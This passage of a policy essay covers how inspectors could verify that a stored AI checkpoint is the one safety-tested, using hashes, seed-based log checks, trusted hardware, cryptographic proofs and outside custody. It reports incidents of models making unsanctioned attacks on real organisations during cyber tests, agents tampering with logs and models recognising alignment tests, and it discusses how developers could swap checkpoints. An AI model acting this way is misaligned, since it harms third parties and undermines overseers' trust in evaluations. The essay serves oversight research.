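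These figures assume that every run is independent. But evaluators often give a model the same few tasks many times, and attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 200 runs consist of 20 attempts at each of 10 tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between attempts at the same task. They would provide only about as much evidence about hacking tasks in general as 42 runs on separate tasks. Anthropic similarly says that, in one of its own experiments, drawing more samples from the same moments would have added little precision.

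Inspectors can also mislead themselves by checking too many results. If they retest 20 unrelated evaluations of a model that has not changed, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one result will differ significantly from the original at the 5 percent level. They should choose the important evaluations beforehand, and retest any surprising failure before accusing anyone.

### Repeating a test of an agent

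Long agent tasks, unlike short questions, are too expensive to repeat thousands of times. In four incidents that Anthropic examined in 2026, single runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 1,530 runs would take 15,300 hours per version. Inspectors could run many copies at once, but they would still have to pay for the computing.

The websites and software an agent used, and any other models it worked with or against, may also have changed. The date can matter too. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 treated a system clock showing 2026 as evidence that its environment was staged, so an inspector who repeated the test in 2030 would at least need to set the clock back.

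Nobody can or should repeat the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test of July 2026. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly have been anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Agents had internet access, which was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Restoring the old conditions to estimate the rate more precisely would expose more people and organisations to attack.

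The institute could still study the behaviour because it had continued access to the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe editing a summary of the work so far, of the kind agents use to keep track of long tasks. They changed its description of the model's situation, then let the model continue from there. A simulator with no internet access replaced the real services and wrote plausible replies using information from the original transcripts. In other trials, they stopped the model and asked whether its plan was within the rules and whether the plan would hurt anyone.

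In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. By October, the team could test how much that understanding mattered. Mythos 5 often continued even when the edited summary contained strong evidence that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When asked separately, it often judged the same action harmful. The original transcript contained only one version of events, so it could not have shown how the model would respond to different evidence.

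The team also placed eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Most of the models sometimes attempted similar unsanctioned attacks, and Mythos 5 did so most often. Newer Claude models did so less often, but they were also more likely to suspect an alignment test, so they may have learned to recognise the test instead of becoming safer. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays of the July incident because it too often recognised the simulation.

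Anthropic acknowledges another weakness of replays in its own experiments. If a replay begins after the model has already misbehaved, the model may continue to misbehave. Replays can show which evidence or instructions would have changed its next steps, but they are a poor way to measure how often it would have started misbehaving. To measure that, evaluators need complete simulated runs, in which the simulator has to guess the result whenever the model tries something new.

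Järviniemi and colleagues also needed more access than ordinary customers get, because they read the models' full reasoning and ran the models with the cyber filters switched off. Keeping an old model available to the public, as Anthropic has with Claude Opus 3, might not give inspectors enough access for this kind of work.

### What stored transcripts can answer

Transcripts are much cheaper to keep than working models, and for many questions they are better evidence because they record what the model did in the original test. Rerunning the model produces new behaviour, which may be different.

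Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past runs, which the company began on July 23 after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Within a day, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking exercises and gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were offline, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic used the transcripts to identify the organisations and work out how Claude got in. The two organisations Anthropic had made contact with by July 30 had not noticed anything.

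The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs such as public web addresses selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The UK institute had meanwhile scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

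Someone still has to interpret what a search finds. In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude's written reasoning described the targets as part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after further experiments, deciding that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. It also decided that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

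One of the experiments tested an internal research model that had broken into a real company's systems and then stopped when it recognised the company. In July, Anthropic had treated this as an encouraging sign that newer models behaved better. It later restarted the model many times from just before it had stopped, letting it take up to 10 further actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5 percent of the replays, so the original run had been lucky, at least over so few actions. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped eventually. If every 10 actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the chance within 100 actions would be about 43 percent, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent.

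Anthropic could also test what had made the model stop. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic could get these results only because it still had the model, since the transcript alone would not have shown them. The model was unreleased, and Anthropic's promise to preserve weights may not cover it.

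*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single AI research evaluation that produced almost 13 million tokens. Evaluators have to use other models to help read transcripts this long, and the choice of reading model and instructions can affect what they find. The paper's software links each label that a model assigns to the relevant part of the transcript, so that a person can check it.

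Agents may also corrupt the records. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents tried to tamper with logs during OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. A reader commenting on the report complained that the outside investigators had no access to the model behind 95 percent of the activity and apparently could not run experiments to find out what caused it. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review of the Claude incidents in which METR would receive the transcripts and be able to query the relevant models.

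### Testing an old model with new methods

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that misbehaviour this serious was likely. The company had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. After the incidents, it built one and tested several models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, against about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The earlier safety report could therefore have described every test accurately and still missed this behaviour.

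Some new methods of examining a model require its weights. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written descriptions. During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated at 234 points. At 44 of them, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the descriptions can include made-up details. Researchers with a better tool might settle the matter in a few years, but only if someone has kept the weights.

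An older stored model can be easier to test fairly. Developers worry that test questions will leak into training data and inflate a model's score, but a frozen checkpoint cannot have trained on questions written after it was saved. Inspectors could also give several generations of models the same new test, which would compare them better than scores from different tests in different years.

But a better test can produce a worse result even if the original report was accurate. Suppose the developer of Heron 3, the invented model in the earlier manifest, reported that it succeeded in 80 of 400 hacking attempts. Two years later, an inspector runs the stored copy with a new scaffold that improves planning and error recovery, and the model succeeds in 190 of 400. To find out why, the inspector should first rerun the test on the stored copy with the original scaffold. If the model again succeeds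 about 80 times, the report was probably accurate and the new scaffold accounts for the increase. If it succeeds about 190 times, the inspector should look for a mistake in the original test, a false report, or a difference between the stored configuration and the tested one.

In the first case, the developer may still have drawn too strong a conclusion. It would remain true that Heron 3 succeeded in 80 of 400 attempts, but the test could not support a claim about the model's abilities, such as "Heron 3 succeeds at hacking only a fifth of the time." To judge whether such a claim was reasonable under the American bans on false safety statements, an investigator would have to ask whether the developer could have built a scaffold of that quality at the time, and whether it had any sign that its own scaffold was limiting the model's performance.

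## How could an inspector tell that the stored copy is the one tested?

The inspector would have to establish that the stored file has not changed since the test and that it produced the reported results. Lodging a hash with an outsider before the test is an easy way to prove that the file is unchanged, but it does not show that the file produced the results. The surest way to show that is for the evaluator to load the weights and run the test itself. When evaluators can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the most practical method is to save the exact outputs and random seeds and later check them against the stored copy. Trusted hardware can give stronger evidence if the developer has the right chips. Cryptographic proofs now work on very large models, but they are still too slow and too limited for long tests.

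### What a hash can prove

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. No one has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a checkpoint's hash to commit itself to that file without revealing it. If an inspector hashes the stored copy years later and gets the same 64 characters, the file is unchanged.

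A reserve copy contains many files, so the developer can hash every item in the manifest and then hash the list of hashes, which produces a single hash covering them all. Short items, such as a system prompt, need a random number added before hashing, because otherwise someone could work out the text by hashing likely prompts until one matched.

The outsider has to receive the hash before the test. A developer that submitted it afterwards could choose whichever checkpoint suited the results. It could also submit several hashes beforehand and later choose which one to rely on, so the record should name one checkpoint for each test.

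Even then, the developer could register the hash of checkpoint 41 but connect the evaluators to checkpoint 38, which refuses more requests. The stored copy of checkpoint 41 would always match its hash, even though the evaluators never used it. This would be like keeping a sealed reserve bottle of a drug after giving the trial volunteers tablets from a different bottle.

### When the evaluator holds the weights

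If the developer hands over the weights, the evaluator can compute the hash, load the same file and run the test. This proves both links, provided that the evaluator is honest and careful. It works for a model of any size and adds very little time to the test. At one gigabyte a second, a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes to hash.

Many developers will let evaluators use the weights only on the developer's premises, if at all. The evaluators should then wipe the machine and bring their own software, since a rigged computer could display the right hash while running another model. They should also compute the hash on the machine that runs the test, even if a cloud company has already supplied one. Similarly, FDA recommends in draft guidance that when a central pharmacy supplies several study sites, the sites should select the reserve samples, not the pharmacy.

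Regulators of voting systems and slot machines already use such checks. The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems under a voluntary federal programme, and its manual calls for a "trusted build". For this, the testing laboratory erases a computer, installs the tools that turn source code into a working program, and records hashes of that setup. It then loads the source code it has reviewed, builds the program and hashes the result. The manufacturer must also give election officials a way to check that machines in use still match the certified version.

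Slot-machine regulators approve a particular version of a game's software and keep its signature, a hash or similar fingerprint. Many use GLI-11, a technical standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International. Under GLI-11, an inspector must be able to check the software without relying on what the machine displays about itself, either by connecting a separate device or by removing the storage medium and reading it elsewhere.

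A laboratory couldn't rebuild a model's weights in this way, because repeating the training would be enormously expensive and would almost certainly produce different weights. But it could do a trusted build of the rest by converting the checkpoint to the precision used in the test, building the serving software, and hashing both results.

Approved hashes and laboratory builds would therefore be useful for AI too, but the field check is harder to copy. A casino inspector can open the cabinet, but an evaluator using an API sees only the answers, and the server could report the hash of checkpoint 41 while running checkpoint 38. Having the developer sign the report would not help much because, as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out, a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the check is meant to detect.

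### Checking the logs against the stored copy

An inspector with the stored copy can test whether it would have produced the answers in the evaluator's logs. The inspector feeds it each logged prompt with its answer and reads the probability it gives to every token. Because the text is already fixed, a small rounding difference can't change the rest of the answer. The model can also process all the tokens at once, which is three to five times as fast as generating them, according to *DiFR*.

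Probabilities alone are fairly weak evidence, because many different answers could be plausible. *DiFR* also uses the random seed. In the sampling method it studies, the software gives each possible token a score, adds a random amount determined by the seed, and picks the highest total. Suppose the stored model scores "cannot" at 5.0 and "can" at 4.8, and the seed adds 0.1 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the model should have written "can". A token that matches gets a divergence of zero, but if the log has "cannot", that token gets 0.3, the difference between the two totals.

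Honest runs also diverge occasionally because of rounding, but more than 98 percent of their tokens matched in the experiments. The inspector averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with the average for runs known to be honest. This method detected a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The largest model tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 30 billion parameters. On that model, the basic score could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

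The method adds no work for the developer during the test, but it requires the seed, the sampling procedure and the weights. Ordinary customers of a closed model cannot use it because they lack the weights, but an inspector with a reserve copy would have them. The manifest for Heron 3, the invented model in the earlier example, lists sampling settings but no seeds, so the seeds would have to be added. The evaluator should choose the seeds and save the answers itself, because a developer that supplied the logs afterwards could generate new ones from the stored copy.

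This check also works for many tests that nobody can repeat. If an agent read a web page that has since disappeared, the log still contains the text it read, and the inspector can check the agent's next tokens without going online. The log has to include everything the model received and wrote, including any hidden reasoning.

If the developer will not disclose seeds, the server can save fingerprints of the model's internal activity instead. The method in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes, so a million tokens would need about 8 megabytes. In experiments with models of up to 70 billion parameters, the method detected every change of model it was tested on. It also caught altered system prompts, including one with a short instruction to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues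 expect small prompt edits and light further training to be much harder to detect.

Fingerprints have a more serious weakness in safety tests. A developer could have a cautious model write a refusal, then run that refusal through the tested model and record the fingerprints, which would match the stored copy's perfectly. *DiFR* describes such fingerprints as proof that the model could process the text, not that it wrote it. A seed-based check is better here because the inspector can see that the stored model would have chosen different words.

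*DiFR*'s main experiments did not include a checkpoint with slightly more safety training, so it is uncertain how well its method would detect that substitution. But a substitution that improved the safety score must have changed some answers, and the divergence should be largest on those answers. Inspectors should look at the largest divergences as well as the average.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a record of the software loaded there, using a key that nobody can extract. Outsiders can then check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

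Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a safety test inside such an area. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and test software, and neither can see the other's material. The program in the sealed area hashes everything, runs the test, and publishes a signed record that ties the hashes to the result. If the stored copy later has the same hash as the tested weights, an inspector has evidence that it is the model that produced the recorded result. The program must hash the weights itself because the chip's basic record covers only the software present at launch, and the weights arrive later.

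The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Most of the difference came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, while the sealed area roughly doubled the cost.

Newer GPUs have largely removed this penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead of under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology could not span several GPUs, as the largest models require, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that can, with encrypted links between the chips. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation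 Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already runs a service of this kind on Azure and publishes which versions of the model, serving software and system prompt it has approved.

The inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop an attacker with physical access to the machine, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that these systems are not designed to withstand such an attacker. A developer that tests a model in its own data centre has that access, so an independent company's data centre would be safer. Song notes that the method also excludes models served on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. In an agent test, the signed record covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so if the agent uses an outside website, the evaluator also needs a log of what the website returned.

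### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check a computation without seeing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then runs the model on a prompt and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights give the resulting answer. The inspector can check this proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's hardware.

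The computation needed for these proofs has fallen fast. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed publishing benchmark scores with proofs attached. Their largest example, part of an image generator, had about 1.1 million parameters. The slowest to prove was a language model with 250,000 parameters, which took 2,781 seconds per generated token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters.

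According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), FlashProve can prove about 111 tokens a second on one high-end GPU. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. FlashProve has been measured only on passages of 1,024 tokens, far shorter than a long agent run, and its default setting checks only one token per passage. It also does not detect when a developer has cut an answer short, which could remove the harmful part of an answer in a safety test.

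Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole answers, including the random sampling and where the model stops. It handled 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

FlashProve and Sable both prove the behaviour of a model rewritten to use whole numbers, because exact proofs cannot handle ordinary rounding. The rewritten model differs somewhat from the one that developers serve. When each model always picks its most likely token, FlashProve's version picks a different token from the ordinary model 6.8 percent of the time in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. Sable's does so 13.7 percent of the time. Evaluators who wanted such a proof would have to test the whole-number version and show separately that it was as safe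 as the released one.

FlashProve-Next, Song's system, avoids the rewriting by checking random parts of the ordinary computation. Song reports that a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds, and also reports a more limited check on a 30-billion-parameter model. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of an answer's tokens and still pass. Song chose that threshold to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model. It is a poor choice for safety tests, because replacing one sentence can turn a harmful answer into a refusal. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the tokens would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

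*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another sampling method, which took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. An older system that proves the full computation took 388 seconds.

An inspector who can run the stored copy has little need for these proofs. They would be most useful to people without access to it, such as the public. South and colleagues point out that a developer could wait to prove an answer until someone challenges it. The developer would have to keep the weights to do this.

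A developer could eventually let anyone replay its safety tests. It would publish the manifest's hash with the safety report and promise to release the weights on a fixed condition, for example once openly available models had surpassed the old one in every dangerous capability the developer tracks. Outsiders could then check the hash and run the logs through the model. Because of the delay, public replay would be less useful in a dispute about a current model, and publishing the test questions would spoil them for later use.

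### Comparing the released model with the stored copy

The inspector may also want to know whether the public received the tested model. If the developer provides the released weights, the inspector can compare their hash with the stored copy's to determine whether the files are identical. If the released model is available only through an API, the inspector has to compare its answers with the stored copy's.

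In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether two models are the same by giving both the same prompts many times and counting the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the stored copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the released model also match at 12, and one from each match at only 9. The distance between the models is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be about zero if the models were the same. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the inspector shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

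With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compression or a hidden watermark, 77.4 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. *DiFR* reports that a later method, which compares each answer with about 100 from the reference model, could not reliably detect compression to 8 bits. The API-TAIL experiments with a model's previous release showed that closely related models are also hard to tell apart.

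For safety, the choice of prompts may matter most. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue passages from Wikipedia. A model that had changed only in how it answers questions about explosives might pass that test. Zhang and colleagues included two sets of harmful requests when they used the test on resellers, but they warn that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the model faithfully, since it covers only the answers sampled.

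A failed test does not prove fraud, because a different serving stack can also change the answers. The inspector should run the stored weights on the current serving stack before concluding that the developer changed the model.

### A chain of custody for Heron 3

Suppose an outside group tests Heron 3 through the developer's API, without trusted hardware. The evidence could build up as follows:

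| Step | What it establishes | How a substitution could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The developer lodges the manifest's hash and names checkpoint 41 as the one to be tested | Which files the developer says it will use | The server may run another checkpoint |
| The evaluator picks the seeds and makes 400 attempts | The developer cannot prepare answers in advance | The developer may recognise the evaluator's account and send it to checkpoint 38 |
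| The evaluator saves every input and output and lodges a hash of the logs | Nobody can rewrite the logs later | The logs may already contain answers from checkpoint 38 |
| The custodian receives the copy and computes its hash | The copy matches the manifest | The copy may be genuine but never used in the test |
| The inspector runs the logs through the copy | Whether checkpoint 41 would have given those answers | A nearly identical checkpoint may pass |
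| The inspector compares the released model with the copy | Whether the public received the tested model | The models may differ only on prompts that the inspector did not try |

Running the logs through the stored copy is the step most likely to expose a switch to checkpoint 38. It should also reveal a hidden system prompt that told the model to be careful, or a filter that replaced some answers, because without them the stored model would not have written the same text.

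The inspector should check all 400 attempts if possible. If the developer had switched checkpoints for only 20 of them, a random selection of 30 would have about a 20 percent chance of missing all 20. Checking the rest takes more computing, but far less than repeating the test.

A careful cheat would therefore wait until release to switch models. The developer could test and store checkpoint 38, then release checkpoint 41 under the same name, and the hashes and logs would all match. To catch this, the inspector would need the released weights, or servers with trusted hardware that sign each public answer with the model's hash. With only an API, the inspector would have to rely on the statistical comparison, which is weakest when the two checkpoints are closely related.

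## Who should hold the copy, and can it be kept securely?

An outside custodian should hold an encrypted copy, because a developer that stores its own evidence can delete it. No single party should be able to decrypt it, and inspectors should run it only in a secure data centre, which will often have to be the developer's. Nobody can yet promise to protect a model's weights from the most capable governments, so a few very dangerous models may need stricter treatment, including early destruction.

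### Why the drug sponsor does not keep the sample

Some commenters on the interim rule objected to leaving the reserve sample with the testing laboratory. One argued that the applicant should store the sample because it makes and tests the product. Another pointed out that universities, hospitals and clinics may lack the space, the right conditions or the legal authority to hold controlled substances. FDA kept the duty with the laboratory because a sponsor that held the sample could swap or alter it before the agency collected it.

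A laboratory without suitable storage may hire an independent company. The laboratory must give the sponsor the company's name and address, which go into the study data. Under FDA's 2024 draft guidance, independence means that the sponsor and manufacturer do not oversee or direct the storage company. The draft also rules out any organisation that packages or distributes the study drugs.

If a laboratory closes, it must transfer its samples to an independent third party, such as a commercial storage facility or a university, and tell the sponsor where they are. One commenter suggested returning them to the sponsor, which would have been simpler, especially for foreign laboratories, but FDA refused, again to prevent a swap.

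As an exception, a sponsor that runs the study itself may also keep the reserve samples. In its draft, FDA asks the company's clinical unit to act as an independent testing site and follow the usual rules on storage and records. FDA also recommends that a colleague, such as a study nurse, watch the selection and the dosing. These precautions are weaker than outside custody because everyone involved works for the same company. Drug companies rarely run their own studies in people, but AI developers run many of their own safety evaluations, so the same exception would cover much of the safety evidence on AI models.

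Even the main rule often fails, as the many missing and returned samples show. A clinic gains little from storing a customer's product for years.

### The Par case

In July 1989 an FDA investigator asked the generic manufacturer Par Pharmaceutical for a sample of the product it had used in a bioequivalence study, its version of the blood-pressure drug Maxzide. R. K. Patel, a co-founder and senior vice president, reportedly supplied a sample from current production instead, according to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*.

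Another Par official saw the switch, and the matter eventually reached the board. Par told FDA about the switch on July 21, 15 days after it happened, and recalled the drug three days later. Representative John Dingell, whose subcommittee was investigating the generic drug industry, suspected that the study had used Maxzide disguised as Par's product. FDA suggested that Patel might have been hiding the absence of an ingredient, sodium bicarbonate. A chemist with the genuine test sample could probably have told which explanation was right.

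The inspector had to rely on the company to identify its own evidence. Dingell thought a routine inspection would probably have missed the fraud. FDA's interim rule followed 16 months later.

An AI developer could deceive an inspector by handing over the released model instead of the tested one. If the developer had filed the tested model's hash in advance, the inspector would catch the switch. But a hash can't recover a file that the developer has deleted, so the risk of deletion is the main reason to involve an outside custodian.

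### Four possible custodians

| Custodian | Substitution or deletion | Theft | Trade secrets | Ability to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's sealed archive | A lodged hash exposes a swap, but the developer can delete the file | No new site to protect | Stay inside the company | Best |
| Outside evaluator | Low risk if it does not depend on the developer for work | New site, perhaps with a small security team | Staff may also test competitors' models | Knows the test, may lack the chips |
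| Escrow firm | Low risk if the developer cannot withdraw the file | New site, but the copy can stay offline | A contract can forbid anyone to open the file | Usually poor |
| Government body | Low risk of swaps by the developer | An attractive target, though some agencies have highly secure buildings | Companies fear leaks and wider official use | Varies by agency |

A sealed archive held by the developer would be the easiest to set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights to a few data centres and letting another party verify that they are secure, including against insiders. A developer could similarly let outsiders seal the archive and monitor all access to it. They would then know if someone had opened it, but might learn of a deletion too late to prevent it.

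The outside evaluator is the closest match to FDA's choice. But sending the weights to an evaluator that tested the model through an API would create a copy that the test did not require. An evaluator that hopes for more work from the developer may also be tempted to return the copy when asked, as many clinics do with drugs.

Escrow firms already store source code for software customers, who can obtain it if the supplier goes out of business. Such a firm could fill the role of FDA's commercial storage facility. It wouldn't need to run the model, but its contract would have to let an inspector obtain the copy even if the developer objects. The law could give a government body that power, but companies have fought a similar proposal.

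### The fight over trading code

In December 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed rules for automated trading called Regulation AT. Trading firms would have had to keep copies of all the code they used in live trading and record who made each material change, when and why, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*. The CFTC could then have inspected the code under its ordinary record-keeping rules, without a subpoena.

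Many commenters wanted to keep the subpoena requirement. They also feared that hackers could steal code from government servers, as WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016) explains. In November 2016, the CFTC revised the plan to require either a subpoena or a "special call" that the commissioners had approved. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) notes that officials could use a special call to view code at the firm or to demand a copy. It adds that confidentiality rules do not improve the technical security of the CFTC's network.

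CFTC chairman Timothy Massad replied that the agency would only look at records and that firms could keep trading, according to the futures industry association FIA (2016). Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo voted against the revision. In a statement on the CFTC website, he objected that the enforcement division could get code from market-oversight staff without a subpoena. SIFMA's *CFTC Open Meeting on Supplemental Reg AT Proposal* (2016) records his complaint that the plan conflicted with American efforts to stop China from demanding technology companies' source code.

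The dispute spread to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The House of Representatives passed a bill to require the SEC to get a subpoena for trading code. The House Republican Policy Committee argued that collecting such code more freely would make the agency a more attractive target for hackers, according to Bloomberg News' *House Approves Bill That Makes It Harder for SEC to Obtain Trading*.

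The CFTC voted 3 to 2 in 2020 to abandon Regulation AT. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency also rejected any future plan to compel firms to hand over source code without a subpoena. Critics had also attacked the proposal's registration requirements and detailed risk controls, so the dispute over source code was only part of the reason it failed.

A law on reserve copies could avoid some of this opposition by treating storage and access separately. The CFTC can still subpoena trading code, but a subpoena is useless if the firm has deleted the code. A law could require AI developers to deposit a copy but let inspectors open it only with a subpoena or court order. It could also require inspectors to work on secure premises, limit what they take away, and restrict how other officials use that material.

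### Dividing control

As a compromise, the developer could keep the encrypted weights while an outsider holds only the hash. This keeps the developer's secrets in the company and gives thieves no new target. But the developer could delete the file and blame a disk failure.

The outsider could check periodically that the file still exists. The developer would divide the encrypted file into blocks and deposit a hash covering all of them. At each check, the outsider would request 100 blocks at random, and the developer would send each one with the few extra hashes needed to check it against the deposited hash. If 5 percent of the blocks were missing, the chance that the request would include none of them would be 0.95^100, about 0.6 percent. These checks would reveal a loss early but would not restore the missing blocks.

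Another version gives outsiders part of the decryption key. Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic technique, can split a key among three people so that any two can reconstruct it but one alone learns nothing about it. Suppose the key is 7, and a straight line starts at that height and rises by 3 at each step, reaching 10, 13 and 16 at steps one, two and three. The developer, the evaluator and a regulator each receive one of these three points. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point could lie on a line from any starting height. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

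The key to the encrypted copy can be split into three shares, held by the developer, the evaluator and the regulator, so that any two shares open it. None of the three can then open the copy alone, but if the developer stores the file, it can still delete it. It would be better for an outside custodian to store the file. A thief who broke into the custodian's vault couldn't read the file without two shares, and the evaluator and the regulator could still open it together if the developer refused to help or had gone out of business.

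The evaluator should watch the encryption and confirm the hash of the weights immediately beforehand. Otherwise, a developer could encrypt random data, and nobody would notice until an inspector tried to use it. The weights are most exposed later, when an inspector combines two key shares to decrypt them and run the model, perhaps on a wiped machine in the developer's data centre or inside trusted hardware.

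### Every storage site is a target

The research organisation RAND (2024) divides the security of model weights into five levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 3 should stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees, and Level 5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged Level 5 unachievable at the time.

It also warned that thieves can steal a well-protected model if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, and advised companies to keep weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Suppose thieves have an independent 1 percent chance each year of breaking into any one storage site. Their chance of succeeding within five years would be about 5 percent with one site and about 18 percent with four. The number of sites therefore matters more than the number of files, and sending one checkpoint to another organisation may give thieves many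 more opportunities than adding another to an existing vault.

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta's first Llama model and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta's leak came after it shared the weights with approved researchers, and Mistral's came after it shared them with an early customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but found that security varied across the industry.

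An independent vault could be safer than the storage of some developers, who may not meet even basic standards. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said that companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

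A reserve copy is easier to protect than a model in daily use because it doesn't have to serve customers over the internet. For security Level 5, RAND recommends that all weights outside production use stay on a network isolated from the outside world. A reserve copy could stay on an encrypted drive in a guarded room for years.

Running the copy safely is harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of how companies could reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It proposes isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, with physical limits on how quickly data can leave. Two people would have to authorise critical operations, and only tested and signed code could run. An inspector who brought a new scaffold or interpretability tool would have to get it approved first. A developer with sole power to approve software could therefore obstruct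 the inspection.

RAND's Level 5 also rules out alternative ways of recovering encryption keys. Giving key shares to an evaluator and a regulator so that they can open the file without the developer could violate that rule. Lawmakers who wanted to require shared keys would therefore have to accept some loss of security or find another way to guarantee access.

Special hardware might reduce the conflict between security and inspection. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Developing a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth in importance. If such a module could also run the model, a custodian could let inspectors test it without giving anyone a chance to copy the weights.

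The reserve copy's other files need protection too, since the scaffold and serving software may reveal how the developer gets good results from its models. A later RAND report concludes that such insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. The custodian should encrypt the whole reserve copy, and inspectors should see only the parts they need.

### Models that may be too dangerous to keep

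Some tested versions, such as one trained not to refuse harmful requests, would be especially useful to a criminal. A thief could often train an ordinary version to stop refusing, but stealing the test version would save the effort. Filters separate from the model wouldn't help, because the thief could run the weights without them.

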